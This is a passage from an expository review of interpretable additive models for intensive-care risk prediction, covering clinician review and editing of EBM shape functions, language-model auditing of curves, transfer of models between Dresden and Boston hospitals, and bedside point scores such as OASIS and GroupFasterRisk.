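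$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{patients}} |f_j(x_j)|.$$

The algorithm added curves step by step, and the team chose the set with the best AUPRC on validation patients. That set had 80 curves, the most the team had allowed. The same procedure then added five heat maps, for a total of 85 functions.

Three people reviewed the model's functions: a senior physician from the intensive-care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data systems, and the model's developer. They agreed in advance on four possible problems to look for. For each function, they agreed on what it showed, checked it for the four problems, and decided whether any problem justified deleting it. The review took four hours.

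| Problem | Functions with it | Deleted | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces a disparity in health care | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Artefact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Impossible to interpret | 17 | 10 | 7 |

Some functions had more than one problem. In total, 33 of the 85 had at least one, and the team deleted 18 of those. By these counts, more than half of the functions that contradicted medical knowledge stayed in the model.

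The reviewers found no disparities, but this is weak evidence that the model had none. The automatic selection had already dropped sex, for example, so the reviewers never saw a curve for it. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may have removed other important variables that would have helped them spot confounding.

### What the reviewers deleted

Five of the deleted curves described partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. One gave a lower risk to patients whose longest clotting time over three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. Using histograms, the team recognised that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The lower risk in that range came from the way the old procedure measured heart-surgery patients, so it would not apply to future patients.

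Comparing clotting times year by year could have revealed the change without an additive model. But the curves also showed how the model used the outdated values, and the team could remove them without affecting the other variables.

The haematocrit curve, for example, contradicts medical knowledge. Risk should rise as haematocrit, the share of blood volume taken up by red cells, falls. The curve instead showed a raised risk between about 24.9% and 28.5%, and a reduced risk just below and just above that range. The paper describes this curve and one for carbon dioxide as excluded, but its full list of 18 deletions includes neither, so it is unclear whether the team deleted them.

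The team deleted all five heat maps because nobody could interpret them. The most important one combined age with the variation over three days in base excess, a measure of the blood's acid balance. Patients over 71.5 with large variation had a high risk, while patients under 59.5 had a reduced risk whatever the variation. The reviewers could follow the pattern but not work out its clinical meaning, since doctors rarely consider these two variables together.

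The five heat maps were the most important functions in the model and accounted for about 14% of the total importance. The 18 deletions together removed about 29%.

### Accuracy before and after the review

Hegselmann and colleagues tested each version on held-out patients. The ± figures are standard deviations over five splits of the data by time.

| Model | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| EBM, 1,423 curves | 0.151 ± 0.028 | 0.652 ± 0.034 |
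| EBM, 80 curves | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.681 ± 0.026 |
| EBM, 80 curves and 5 heat maps | 0.113 ± 0.018 | 0.646 ± 0.010 |
| EBM after review, 67 curves | 0.119 ± 0.020 | 0.680 ± 0.025 |
| Gradient boosting, 1,423 features | 0.123 ± 0.016 | 0.665 ± 0.036 |
| Recurrent network, time series | 0.095 ± 0.008 | 0.594 ± 0.027 |
| Logistic regression, 130 features | 0.092 ± 0.026 | 0.587 ± 0.016 |
| SAPS II | 0.084 ± 0.025 | 0.607 ± 0.019 |

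They conclude that the review improved performance, and it did, compared with the 85-function model the reviewers saw. But the gain in AUROC probably came from removing heat maps that had made the predictions worse. The 80 curves had already reached an AUROC of 0.681 before the algorithm added the heat maps. An EBM fits its heat maps last and holds the curves fixed, so deleting the heat maps should roughly restore that earlier model. Compared with the 80-curve model, deleting the other 13 functions left the AUROC almost unchanged and lowered the AUPRC from 0.130 to 0.119. The spreads overlap in all these comparisons, though only just for the gain in AUROC.

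The clotting-time deletions should have improved predictions for the held-out patients. The team reserved the most recent years for validation and testing, so most of the held-out measurements probably came from the new procedure. Any benefit was too small to see, or the other deletions cancelled it out.

The reviewers removed a fifth of the curves without a clear loss of accuracy, and the remaining 67 predicted about as well as gradient boosting with all 1,423 features. Both models also performed similarly when the team refitted them on MIMIC-IV.

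Neither model predicted readmission well in Münster. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.057. When set to catch half of the patients who returned or died, the final EBM had a precision of 0.111. For every 1,000 patients leaving intensive care, it would flag about 260 and catch 28 or 29 of the 57 who return or die.

### The reviewers' doubts

The team struggled to decide which functions were bad enough to delete, because most had a questionable part. They deleted a function only if the problem was clear and affected many patients, but many decisions were still borderline. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that other reviewers would often disagree with these decisions, as the twelve doctors did in their earlier questionnaire.

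The reviewers also tended to construct explanations without clear evidence. This is easy to do with the haematocrit curve. Someone could plausibly explain the dip at the lowest values by saying that doctors give those patients transfusions, which protect them, but the plot would look the same if the dip were noise.

When a curve was hard to interpret, the team tended to trust that the algorithm had found something useful, and found it harder to justify deleting the curve. This is worrying because it weakens the review where errors are hardest to see. The deletions fit this pattern, as the team removed all five heat maps but only five of the 12 single-variable curves it had labelled uninterpretable.

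Reviewers found trends and interquartile ranges particularly difficult. They also struggled to judge a patient by one variable at a single moment, because doctors normally consider the whole history. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest letting clinicians choose features they understand before training. They also suggest defining how the hospital will use the model, so that reviewers can set more specific rules for exclusion.

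### Redrawing part of a curve

Deleting a whole curve is wasteful if only a small part of it is wrong. GAM Changer, a program that runs in a web browser, lets users select and change part of a curve. Wang, Kale and colleagues described the prototype in *GAM Changer* (2021) and, in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), reported how physicians had used it.

The simplest tools drag a stretch up or down, flatten it to the level of a neighbouring bin, replace it with a straight line, or set it to zero. Another forces the curve to rise while changing it as little as possible. If $f_k$ is the original height of bin $k$ and $n_k$ the number of patients in it, the tool finds new heights $g_k$ that minimise

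$$\sum_k n_k (g_k - f_k)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_1 \le g_2 \le g_3 \le \cdots$$

For instance, if a bin of 300 patients has a height of 0.5 and the next bin, with 100 patients, has a height of 0.3, the tool sets both to their weighted average, 0.45. It leaves bins that already rise unchanged.

A physician on the research team used the program to edit a model, built from data on 26,564 patients, that predicted whether children at a large hospital would receive treatment for sepsis. In the model's temperature curve, the physician replaced an unexplained peak at about 35.6 °C with a straight line and flattened a dip between 39.4 and 40 °C. The dip might have come from doctors waiting to see whether drugs brought the fever down, and the physician feared that it would make feverish children look healthier than they were.

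The physician forced the curve for fast breathing to rise but rejected a straight line, which would have erased the plateau from 8 to 28 breaths per minute above normal. Rates in that range are common in children with bronchiolitis or asthma, who rarely need treatment for sepsis.

The physician edited the blood-pressure curve more for safety than for accuracy. Predicted risk fell at very low pressures, and the physician raised it, even though the lowest readings were most likely measurement errors. In sepsis, the physician preferred a false alarm to a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that the same preference could do harm in prostate cancer screening, where false positives carry a greater risk.

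The team also edited the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues. Its predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger, so they raised it to match patients slightly under 100. They smoothed a jump of 4.89 percentage points between ages 86 and 87. They set the asthma term to zero, which gives asthmatic patients an average contribution, although their true risk without intensive care could be higher.

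These examples show what the program can do, but not whether the edits were right. The physicians belonged to the research team, and no independent group reviewed their changes. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor its performance there.

### When other variables carry the same effect

Deleting a curve after training has the same weakness as leaving a variable out beforehand, since related variables can still carry its effect. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, explain that EBMs split the shared signal of highly correlated features evenly. When they gave an EBM two identical copies of a variable, each curve learned half of the effect. Deleting one copy's curve would leave the other half in the model, and refitting without that copy would make the remaining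 curve learn the whole effect.

If a suspect variable is kept during training, its curve can absorb at least part of the unwanted effect, which would otherwise go to the correlated variables. This is a reason to delete the curve after training, without refitting, rather than leave the variable out from the start.

The Münster team removed all five curves for clotting time but was less thorough with body temperature. It removed two curves for the lowest recent temperature but kept the curves for median temperature and its trend, so some of the pattern that the reviewers rejected may remain.

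Deleting a curve can also make a model worse when two curves partly cancel. In the earlier GCS example, the curve for the total score rose by 0.1 per point, which offset part of the 0.3 per point fall in each component's curve. A reviewer who deleted the total curve because it sloped the wrong way would change the net effect of each eye-opening point from −0.2 to −0.3, exaggerating the benefit of a higher score by half.

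Bosschieter and colleagues offer a way to check for both problems. For a group $G$ of related variables, they add the contributions for each patient before taking the absolute value:

$$I_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{patients}} \left|\sum_{j \in G} f_j(x_j)\right|.$$

A team could compute the importance of all the temperature curves as a group before and after a deletion, without retraining the model, to see how much influence temperature still has. If the group is less important than one of its members, the curves partly cancel each other out, and deleting one is risky. In an artificial test with two highly correlated variables that had opposite effects, the group was less important than either variable alone.

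GAM Changer has a simpler safeguard. When a user selects part of a curve, the tool lists the variables whose distribution among the affected patients differs most from the rest of the data. For the edit to patients over 100, sex was near the top of the list because most of them were women. The list shows whom an edit will affect, but not how much of the removed effect remains in other curves.

### Whether an edit costs accuracy

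Training fits the curves to the data, so almost any edit will make the model fit the training patients slightly worse. The edit for patients over 100 lowered accuracy on 5,000 patients by 0.0004, or two fewer correct predictions. Wang and colleagues called this loss negligible in 2021 and expected the edited model to work better on new patients, but they did not test that expectation.

The edit could hardly have changed overall accuracy because it affected only 28 of the 5,000 patients, so the small drop is not very reassuring. Among those 28, the edited model made two more errors, which lowered accuracy by seven percentage points. Both errors were predictions of death for patients who survived, which the physicians considered the safer kind of error. GAM Changer can show accuracy for the affected patients alone, but 28 people are too few to judge an edit.

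How to test an edit depends on the reason for making it. If a dip is noise, smoothing it should not make predictions worse for new patients, which a team can check on held-out records. If treatment caused the dip, as may have happened with asthma, held-out records from the same hospital contain the same effect and can make a correct edit look like a mistake.

Edits can also disturb calibration. Deleting a centred curve leaves the average log-odds unchanged, but raising part of a curve increases it. After several upward edits, the model may overestimate risk in general. Adjusting the constant can correct the average without changing the edited shapes.

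Another option is to choose a different model that already has an acceptable curve. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) approximates the set of additive models that fit a dataset almost equally well. Of 10,000 models sampled from that set for MIMIC-II, 7,012 had a sudden drop in the P/F curve near a ratio of 330, while some of the others jumped upwards there. The bin at that ratio held only about 0.012% of the data, so changing its height had almost no effect on the fit. Chen and colleagues found thousands of filled-in values near this ratio, which is hard to reconcile with such a small bin unless the two studies prepared the data or drew the bins differently.

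A user can pick a model with a smaller jump or no jump from this set and lose almost no accuracy. But if very different curves fit equally well, the user cannot tell from the data which is correct and has to choose based on medical knowledge or preference.

That freedom worries some practitioners. When seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model of loan repayments, one warned that "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Another preferred to retrain the model until it learned the expected pattern, because that seemed more objective. GAM Changer records every edit, lets users undo it and asks them to confirm all changes before saving. Wang and colleagues concede that these safeguards do not prevent harmful or malicious edits.

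### Inspection by language models

Large language models could reduce the work of checking dozens of plots. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) converted each curve of a pneumonia EBM into a text list of ranges with their heights and uncertainty limits, then gave the lists to OpenAI's GPT-4 one at a time. GPT-4 flagged that the albumin curve included negative albumin values, which are impossible, and that risk fell at very high levels of sodium and creatinine. It suggested that either sparse data or more aggressive care might explain the creatinine pattern. The worked examples identify problems but don't include the repairs mentioned in the title.

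Some of GPT-4's answers were wrong or misleading. It listed it as surprising that risk falls as blood pressure rises, although low pressure is a well-known danger sign in acute illness. It also gave an average 82-year-old a 57.2% risk of dying, and the researchers marked the answer correct. GPT-4 had converted the age contribution of 0.29 directly into a probability, leaving out the model's constant. If the constant matches the overall death rate of 10.9%, the risk is about 14%.

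An older model, GPT-3.5, listed five surprising patterns in a pneumonia model that the researchers had never shown it. GPT-4 did not do this.

In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4's basic curve-reading skills on 31 curves from several datasets. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly, recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rose or only fell, and found the largest jump in 27 of the 31. When the researchers turned curves upside down, its descriptions changed to match, which suggests that it was not just repeating what it knew about the subject. One clinician rated its comment on creatinine as accurate and potentially useful.

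A much stronger test came in November 2026 with *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models, including two EBMs, on records from a stroke trial and made 24 copies with one deliberate flaw each. Some copies underestimated risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible step. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, audited every model three times without seeing the curves. It could only submit invented patients and receive predictions.

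GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, including all 18 runs on flawed EBMs, and usually listed it first. The median run took 16 minutes. A script that Liu and Yang designed to detect these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The prompt also listed the three kinds for GPT-6 Astra, and most of the flaws were large, so the test does not show how well the model would find a subtle or unfamiliar one.

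False alarms were the main difficulty. GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 22.5 problems per run on EBMs, compared with 1.5 on logistic regressions, largely because an EBM's curves are made of steps. Across all models, 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. Most of these failed reports described real steps or effects that were smaller than the test required, but 15% of the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. On models without a planted flaw, 21 of 24 runs still reported at least one problem, so a long list does not mean a model is unsafe.

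With an EBM, a reviewer can check a reported step on the plot, but it is harder to know whether a strange pattern holds in patients. Of the 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra found in the unaltered models, only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables.

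## Moving a model between hospitals: Dresden and Boston

A model that passes review in one hospital may fail in another, where patients differ and staff record measurements differently. Bohlen and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 94,458 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV and the records of 25,062 surgical and anaesthetic patients at the university hospital in Dresden. They trained each model on one hospital's data and tested it on data from both.

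The models used the 28 variables that both hospitals record, nearly all averaged over 24 hours. The three tasks were to predict death in intensive care, a stay of at least seven days, and a return to intensive care within 72 hours of leaving. The death rate was 7.3% in Boston and 5.7% in Dresden.

Bohlen and colleagues compared six models at three levels of complexity. Logistic regression and a single decision tree were the simplest. The EBM and IGANN, both additive models that fit curves, were in the middle, and two opaque models, XGBoost and a neural network, were the most complex. The team expected the opaque models to perform very well at the hospital where they were trained but to lose more performance than the others at a new hospital, because a flexible model can learn patterns that exist in only one hospital.

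### Two measures of the loss

The first measure is the change in a model's AUROC between its home hospital and the new one:

$$\Delta_{\text{home}}(f) = \text{AUROC}_{\text{new}}(f) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{home}}(f).$$

The second compares the model with the best of the six models that made the same move:

$$\Delta_{\text{best}}(f) = \text{AUROC}_{\text{new}}(f) - \max_{g}\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{new}}(g).$$

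The model whose score drops least in a new hospital may not be the one that scores highest there. A model that guessed at random, for example, would show no drop. Suppose one model scores 0.90 at home and 0.80 in the new hospital, while another scores 0.82 and 0.78. The second model's score drops less, but a hospital choosing between them should take the first because it scores higher in the new hospital.

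| Task | Home AUROC, Dresden | Home AUROC, Boston | Drop from Dresden to Boston | Drop from Boston to Dresden | Best after moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | XGBoost 0.897, EBM 0.893 | XGBoost 0.885, EBM 0.876 | 0.065 (logistic regression) to 0.115 (neural network) | 0.061 (logistic regression) to 0.102 (neural network) | EBM in both directions |
| Stay of 7 days or more | EBM 0.737 | XGBoost 0.784 | 0.008 (logistic regression) to 0.089 (neural network) | 0.150 (logistic regression) to 0.201 (XGBoost) | Logistic regression in both directions |
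| Readmission | EBM 0.642 | XGBoost 0.646 | 0.012 (decision tree) to 0.096 (neural network) | 0.043 (logistic regression) to 0.092 (XGBoost) | EBM in one direction, logistic regression in the other |

In predicting death, the EBM's AUROC was less than 0.01 below XGBoost's at the hospital where the models were trained, and higher than every other model's at the other hospital. It still fell considerably after the transfer: no model's AUROC fell by less than logistic regression's, so the EBM's was at most 0.828 in Boston and 0.815 in Dresden. A locally trained EBM beat the transferred one by at least 0.048 in Boston and 0.078 in Dresden. These gaps are much larger than the EBM's deficit against XGBoost, so where the training patients came from mattered much more than whether the model was additive.

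The first measure is misleading for length of stay. Logistic regression trained in Dresden lost only 0.008 in Boston, but long stays were easier to predict there, and an XGBoost model trained in Boston still scored more than 0.05 higher. When XGBoost was moved from Boston to Dresden, it fell from 0.784 to 0.583, not far above chance. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that length of stay depends on each hospital's policies and on clinical judgment, so predictions of it may transfer less well than predictions of death.

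The researchers call readmission the task that transferred most consistently, since its scores dropped moderately. But those scores were closer to guessing to begin with. XGBoost trained in Boston fell from 0.646 to 0.554 in Dresden, losing 63% of its advantage over guessing. When predicting death, XGBoost lost at most 27% of its advantage in the same move.

### What the rank tests can establish

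To check whether these differences were consistent, Bohlen and colleagues made five slightly different training sets and five slightly different test sets for each hospital. This gave 25 evaluations of each model in each scenario. In every evaluation they ranked the six models from 1 (least loss) to 6, so models of equal quality would all average about 3.5. The Friedman test asks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, and the Nemenyi test then looks for the pairs that differ. With $k$ models and $N$ evaluations, two average ranks must be at least

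$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

apart, where $q$ is 2.85 for six models at the 5% level. For 25 evaluations the threshold is about 1.5.

Logistic regression ranked best on all three tasks for the drop in performance from the home hospital, with average ranks between 1.2 and 1.5. The EBM ranked 2.1 for death but 4.0 for readmission, not much better than the neural network's 4.6. When models were ranked instead by their gap to the best transferred model, the EBM came first for death essentially every time, with an average rank of 1.0. Logistic regression led on the other two tasks, but its lead over the EBM was not significant.

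By the first measure, the tests often showed no significant difference between IGANN and the EBM, but the EBM was clearly better at predicting death in the new hospital. Both models are sums of curves, so additivity can't fully explain why the EBM transferred well.

All 25 evaluations reuse the same patients, so a significant result means only that the ranking would probably hold in another sample from Dresden and Boston, and is not evidence about a third hospital. The team also chose every model's settings by its AUROC at the hospital where it was trained. With fewer or shallower trees, XGBoost's AUROC might have dropped less at the other hospital, although developers normally tune for the data they have.

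### How many local patients are enough

A hospital with few records must either train a model on them alone or borrow data from elsewhere. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) described the natural expectation that a local model would start out worse than a transferred one and overtake it as patients accumulated. Bohlen and colleagues looked for this crossover in Dresden by training one set of models on 250 to 16,000 Dresden patients, in steps of 250, and a second set on the same patients plus 55,832 from MIMIC-IV.

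| Model | Dresden patients at which local data alone became better | Expected deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 | 29 |
| EBM | 1,250 | 71 |
| XGBoost | 4,250 | 242 |

These results are for predicting death, and those for the other two tasks were similar. The expected deaths are 5.7% of each total. Dresden's records cover about 20 years and average roughly 1,250 patients a year, so a unit of that size would collect enough patients for a local EBM in a year and for a local XGBoost in about three and a half years.

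Logistic regression crosses over early partly because it has few parameters to estimate, essentially one slope per variable. Pooling can also hurt it more, because it fits one slope even when a variable has different effects in the two hospitals. With 500 local patients, 99% of the data used to fit that slope comes from Boston.

Each threshold compares a local model with a pooled model of the same type. A hospital with 600 patients can expect its own logistic regression to beat a pooled logistic regression, but a pooled EBM might beat both. The team advises using logistic regression with about 250 to 2,000 local patients, an EBM with 500 to 3,000, and XGBoost only above 4,500. These ranges overlap, and they come from one hospital borrowing data from one other. The thresholds show how many local patients a hospital needs to do without borrowed data, but a finished model trained only on Boston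 patients would be easier to beat.

Using data from several hospitals may work better. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) trained deep neural networks on four intensive-care databases, including MIMIC. Pooling the other databases reduced the drop in performance at a new hospital, and the pooled models often did about as well as the best single-source model. When the pool also included the test hospital, the models generally matched or outperformed single-source models. In Dresden, by contrast, the Boston data eventually made performance worse. One possible reason is that a model trained on several hospitals is less likely to learn patterns specific to one of them, whereas Dresden's data were combined with a much larger set from a single hospital.

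### Curves that point in opposite directions

To find out why models lose accuracy, Bohlen and colleagues trained the same kind of model in each hospital and plotted both curves for each variable together, with histograms of the patients' values. If the curves agree, the variable should transfer. The curves agreed for heart rate, with the EBM's predicted risk lowest at 70 to 80 beats per minute in both hospitals and higher on either side. They also agreed for the pressure of carbon dioxide in the blood, with the lowest risk at around 40 mmHg.

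Models trained in Boston gave a higher risk to patients with a lower fraction of inspired oxygen, and models trained in Dresden did the reverse. The average recorded value was 54.7% in Boston and 30.7% in Dresden. Bohlen and colleagues think the likely cause is that Dresden records room air as 21% for patients who are not on a ventilator. The value is missing for 46% of Boston's patients and only 1% of Dresden's.

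A hypothetical example shows how recording alone could reverse the curve's direction. One patient needs 60% oxygen for four hours after a planned operation, then breathes room air for the remaining 20 hours. A second, sicker patient stays on a ventilator at 45% oxygen all day.

| Patient | 24-hour average if staff record room air | 24-hour average if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering from surgery | 27.5% | 60% |
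| On a ventilator all day | 45% | 45% |

The sicker patient has the higher average when room air is recorded, but the lower average when it is not. A model trained at the second hospital would therefore associate low values with higher risk, and at the first hospital it would raise the predicted risk of patients who are breathing room air without help. If this is what happened, filling in the missing room-air values before training would fix the problem, while redrawing the curve would only hide it.

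The Glasgow Coma Scale is a milder case. Lower scores meant higher risk in both hospitals, but the relationship was weaker in Dresden. The score is missing for 56% of patients there, compared with 0.2% in Boston, and the lowest score, 3, is more common. Bohlen and colleagues suspect that the two hospitals scored sedated patients differently.

Lactate, by contrast, is missing mostly in Boston, where 40% of patients have no value, compared with only 0.3% in Dresden. Boston's recorded average is also higher, at 2.16 against 1.48, as one would expect if its doctors mainly test patients they are worried about and Dresden tests nearly everyone. The team filled in every missing value using similar patients, so the models could not learn anything from which values were missing.

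Albumin, a blood protein, is the most worrying example because its values were distributed similarly in the two hospitals, so the histograms showed no sign of a problem. In Boston a higher level went with a lower risk, which agrees with the medical literature, but the Dresden models learned the opposite. Bohlen and colleagues attribute this to unidentified confounding. They also found more than 90% overlap in the ranges of all the features, which researchers usually take as a good sign for transfer, but a hospital that ran only that check would have missed the problem with albumin.

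### What the plots leave unexplained

XGBoost has no curves to plot, so the team used SHAP values for Dresden's test patients. Judging by these, XGBoost had learned the same directions of effect as the simpler models, including those that were wrong for a new hospital. Reversed curves can therefore explain why every model lost accuracy, but not why the opaque models lost more.

Bohlen and colleagues conclude that the opaque models also rely on subtle local patterns. Interactions between variables are the most likely candidates, since they are hard to see in a SHAP plot. This is still a guess, because nobody has yet removed the interactions from the Boston XGBoost and measured how much of the extra loss disappears.

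The team recommends comparing curves before adopting any outside model, and says even a small hospital could do this without the original training data. But the hospital needs a local curve for the comparison, and if it has enough patients to draw one reliably, it may have enough to train its own EBM. With fewer patients, its doctors can still review the borrowed curves and check whether their unit measures each variable the same way. They would probably notice the oxygen problem in their first meeting, but they would miss the albumin problem because the Boston curve looks medically correct.

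Another approach tries to build resistance into the training. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, apply a method that separates errors shared by a whole group from errors that vary within it. If the groups are hospitals, $e_i$ is the error for patient $i$, and $\bar e_{h(i)}$ is the average error in that patient's hospital, the method minimises

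$$\sum_i \left(e_i - \bar e_{h(i)}\right)^2 + \gamma \sum_i \bar e_{h(i)}^{\,2}.$$

When $\gamma$ is 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on errors shared across a hospital, which discourages relationships that make predictions systematically too high or too low at some hospitals. Londschien and colleagues also extend the method to boosted trees. The method might not penalize a reversed oxygen curve, because the curve could overestimate some patients' risk and underestimate others' while leaving the hospital's average error near zero.

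### The Münster model on MIMIC-IV

Hegselmann and colleagues also report results from Boston for the Münster readmission model, whose curves three reviewers inspected, and describe them as external validation. They selected 19,108 MIMIC-IV stays with similar rules and rebuilt 41 of the 42 variables behind the final model. On these patients, the EBM had an AUROC of 0.760 and an AUPRC of 0.221, compared with 0.772 and 0.232 for gradient boosting.

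However, the team retrained both models on MIMIC-IV before testing them, so it never used the Münster curves to make predictions for Boston patients. It kept only the chosen features, the settings and the type of model. The result shows that this procedure can produce an EBM about as accurate as gradient boosting in a second hospital. In the Dresden study's terms, it compares two home AUROCs and does not measure transfer loss.

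The team had a practical reason to refit the model, since Boston's staff recorded some variables, such as blood loss, differently. Refitting also discarded much of the doctors' review. The Boston model kept the reviewers' choice of features, but its 66 curves were new, and the team reported only how well they predicted. A hospital that refitted the model in the same way would need to hold its own four-hour inspection.

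Both models did much better in Boston than in Münster, where the EBM's AUROC was 0.680. Hegselmann and colleagues attribute this mainly to the quality of MIMIC-IV's data, without analysing it in depth. They also state that the external validity of their results is low.

The Boston figure is well above the 0.646 that the best local model reached for readmission on MIMIC-IV in the Dresden study. The gap has several possible causes. The two studies chose their patients differently, Hegselmann and colleagues also counted deaths after discharge, and only the Münster model included drug and breathing-tube variables. Variables that improve prediction at the hospital where a model was developed may be the ones that transfer worst to other hospitals.

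### Two hospitals, daily averages and no calibration

Dresden's records cover surgical and anaesthetic intensive care, whereas Boston's MIMIC-IV also includes medical patients, so part of the loss may come from the mix of patients. Comparing only surgical patients in both places would help to separate this effect from that of the change of country. Measuring how much losses vary between hospitals would need larger collections, such as the multi-centre database that Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara used in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* to study performance across hospitals and groups of patients.

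Daily averages are another limitation because they can depend heavily on which hours staff record, as the oxygen example shows. The study cannot show whether minimum and maximum values would transfer better or worse.

The most serious omission for a doctor is calibration. Bohlen and colleagues chose AUROC partly because it lets them compare hospitals without calibrating the models. Boston's death rate was higher than Dresden's, so a Boston model could rank Dresden's patients well and still overestimate their risk. Lowering an additive model's constant would correct a uniform overestimate, but not a reversed curve.

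Other studies suggest that the problem is common. The pooled neural networks in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* frequently overestimated risk, even where they ranked patients well. In *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, de Hond, Kant and colleagues moved a readmission model to Leiden, where its calibration was poor and became good only after they recalibrated it. The retrained model had an AUROC of 0.79.

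### Evidence of use on the ward

None of the additive-model studies described so far reports routine use in intensive care, or a trial of whether such a model improved patients' treatment. Bohlen and colleagues come closest to a practical decision, with a numerical study that uses predicted risks to set how many patients each nurse looks after. Models that transferred badly produced unbalanced workloads, but the study involved no real nurses or patients.

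*Machine learning identifies ICU outcome predictors in a multicenter COVID-19 cohort* fitted an EBM to data from 1,039 patients in a German registry, 443 of whom entered it prospectively. "Prospectively" here means that staff collected the data as those patients were treated, not that anyone used the model's predictions to treat them.

*Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that Santeon, a group of seven Dutch teaching hospitals, began introducing a program called Pacmed Critical in 2023. The program estimates the risk that a patient who leaves intensive care will return or die unexpectedly within seven days, and the doctor decides whether to discharge the patient. The article does not describe the program as an additive model. It also covers a new model from Leiden that was designed to be readable and sorts patients into five risk groups. That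 model was not yet in clinical use in August 2026.

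## Reducing the curves to a bedside point score

Intensive-care units have long used additive models in the form of severity scores, which divide each variable into a few ranges and give each range a whole number of points. Staff add up the points, and a formula turns the total into a risk of death. Each row of the points table is a shape function with wide steps.

### One row of OASIS

The Oxford Acute Severity of Illness Score (OASIS) uses ten variables from the first day in intensive care and needs no blood tests. EL-Manzalawy, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *OASIS +*, give its formula for the risk of death as

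$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.1275\,s\,-\,6.1746)}},$$

where $s$ is the total number of points. On the log-odds scale, this is a constant of −6.1746 plus 0.1275 for every point, so the points for age translate directly into a curve.

| Age | Points | Contribution to log-odds | Odds of death multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 24–53 | 3 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| 54–77 | 6 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
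| 78–89 | 9 | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| 90 and over | 7 | 0.89 | 2.4 |

The fall after age 90, which a reviewer would question on any curve, may occur because doctors admit only the fitter patients of that age. In the MIMIC-III training data of EL-Manzalawy and colleagues, the median total was 30 for survivors and 39 for patients who died, which the formula converts to risks of 8.7% and 23%.

SAPS II also adds up points, but it is not exactly additive in log-odds because its conversion formula, as given in ClinCalc's *SAPS II Calculator*, includes the logarithm of the total. One more point adds about 0.16 to the log-odds of a patient with 10 points, but only about 0.09 for a patient with 50.

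### How GroupFasterRisk builds a score

The designers of most older scores chose variables, cut-offs and points using a mix of statistical tests and medical judgement. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) presents GroupFasterRisk, an algorithm that makes all three choices together. The final version appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in April 2025.

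The training data cover the first intensive-care stays of 30,238 MIMIC-III patients and include 49 candidate variables from existing scores. Many of these variables are the lowest or highest value of a measurement in the first 24 hours.

The algorithm starts by turning each variable into yes/no questions, such as whether the patient is 60 or younger. If $z_j$ is 1 when the answer to question $j$ is yes and 0 otherwise, the model is

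$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j}{m},$$

where the weights $w_j$ are whole numbers and $m$ sets how much one point is worth. In the 15-variable score, four questions make up the age row:

| Question | Weight if yes |
|---|---|
| 45 or younger? | −4 |
| 60 or younger? | −3 |
| 74 or younger? | −4 |
| 80 or younger? | −2 |

A 70-year-old answers yes to the last two questions, which gives a sum of −6. The printed card adds 13 to every sum in this row so that the youngest group gets 0. The 70-year-old therefore gets 7 points, and anyone over 80 gets the full 13.

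The algorithm searches for weights that minimise the log loss. The user limits both the number of non-zero weights and the number of variables. The limit on variables keeps the card short. Without it, a run with the same settings as the ten-variable score used more than 20 variables, most with a single cut-off.

Finding the best whole-number weights is too slow at this size, so the algorithm first allows decimals. It builds the model gradually, keeping several promising versions at each stage in case the one that looks best early leads to a poor result. It then rounds the weights to whole numbers.

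Rounding each weight to the nearest whole number can ruin a score. Suppose three danger signs each add 0.4 to the log-odds. All three weights would round to 0, so the score would omit the full 1.2 for a patient with every sign. To avoid this, GroupFasterRisk tries different values of the multiplier $m$. With $m = 5$, each sign gets 2 points, worth exactly 0.4. It also rounds one weight at a time, choosing the direction that best preserves the fit given the rounding done so far. If $m$ had to be 1, it might round one weight up and the other two down, so that a patient with all three signs would get 1.0 instead of 0.

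AutoScore, an earlier program, scales the weights and rounds each to the nearest whole number. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, it sometimes produced scores with an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that patients with more points were less likely to die.

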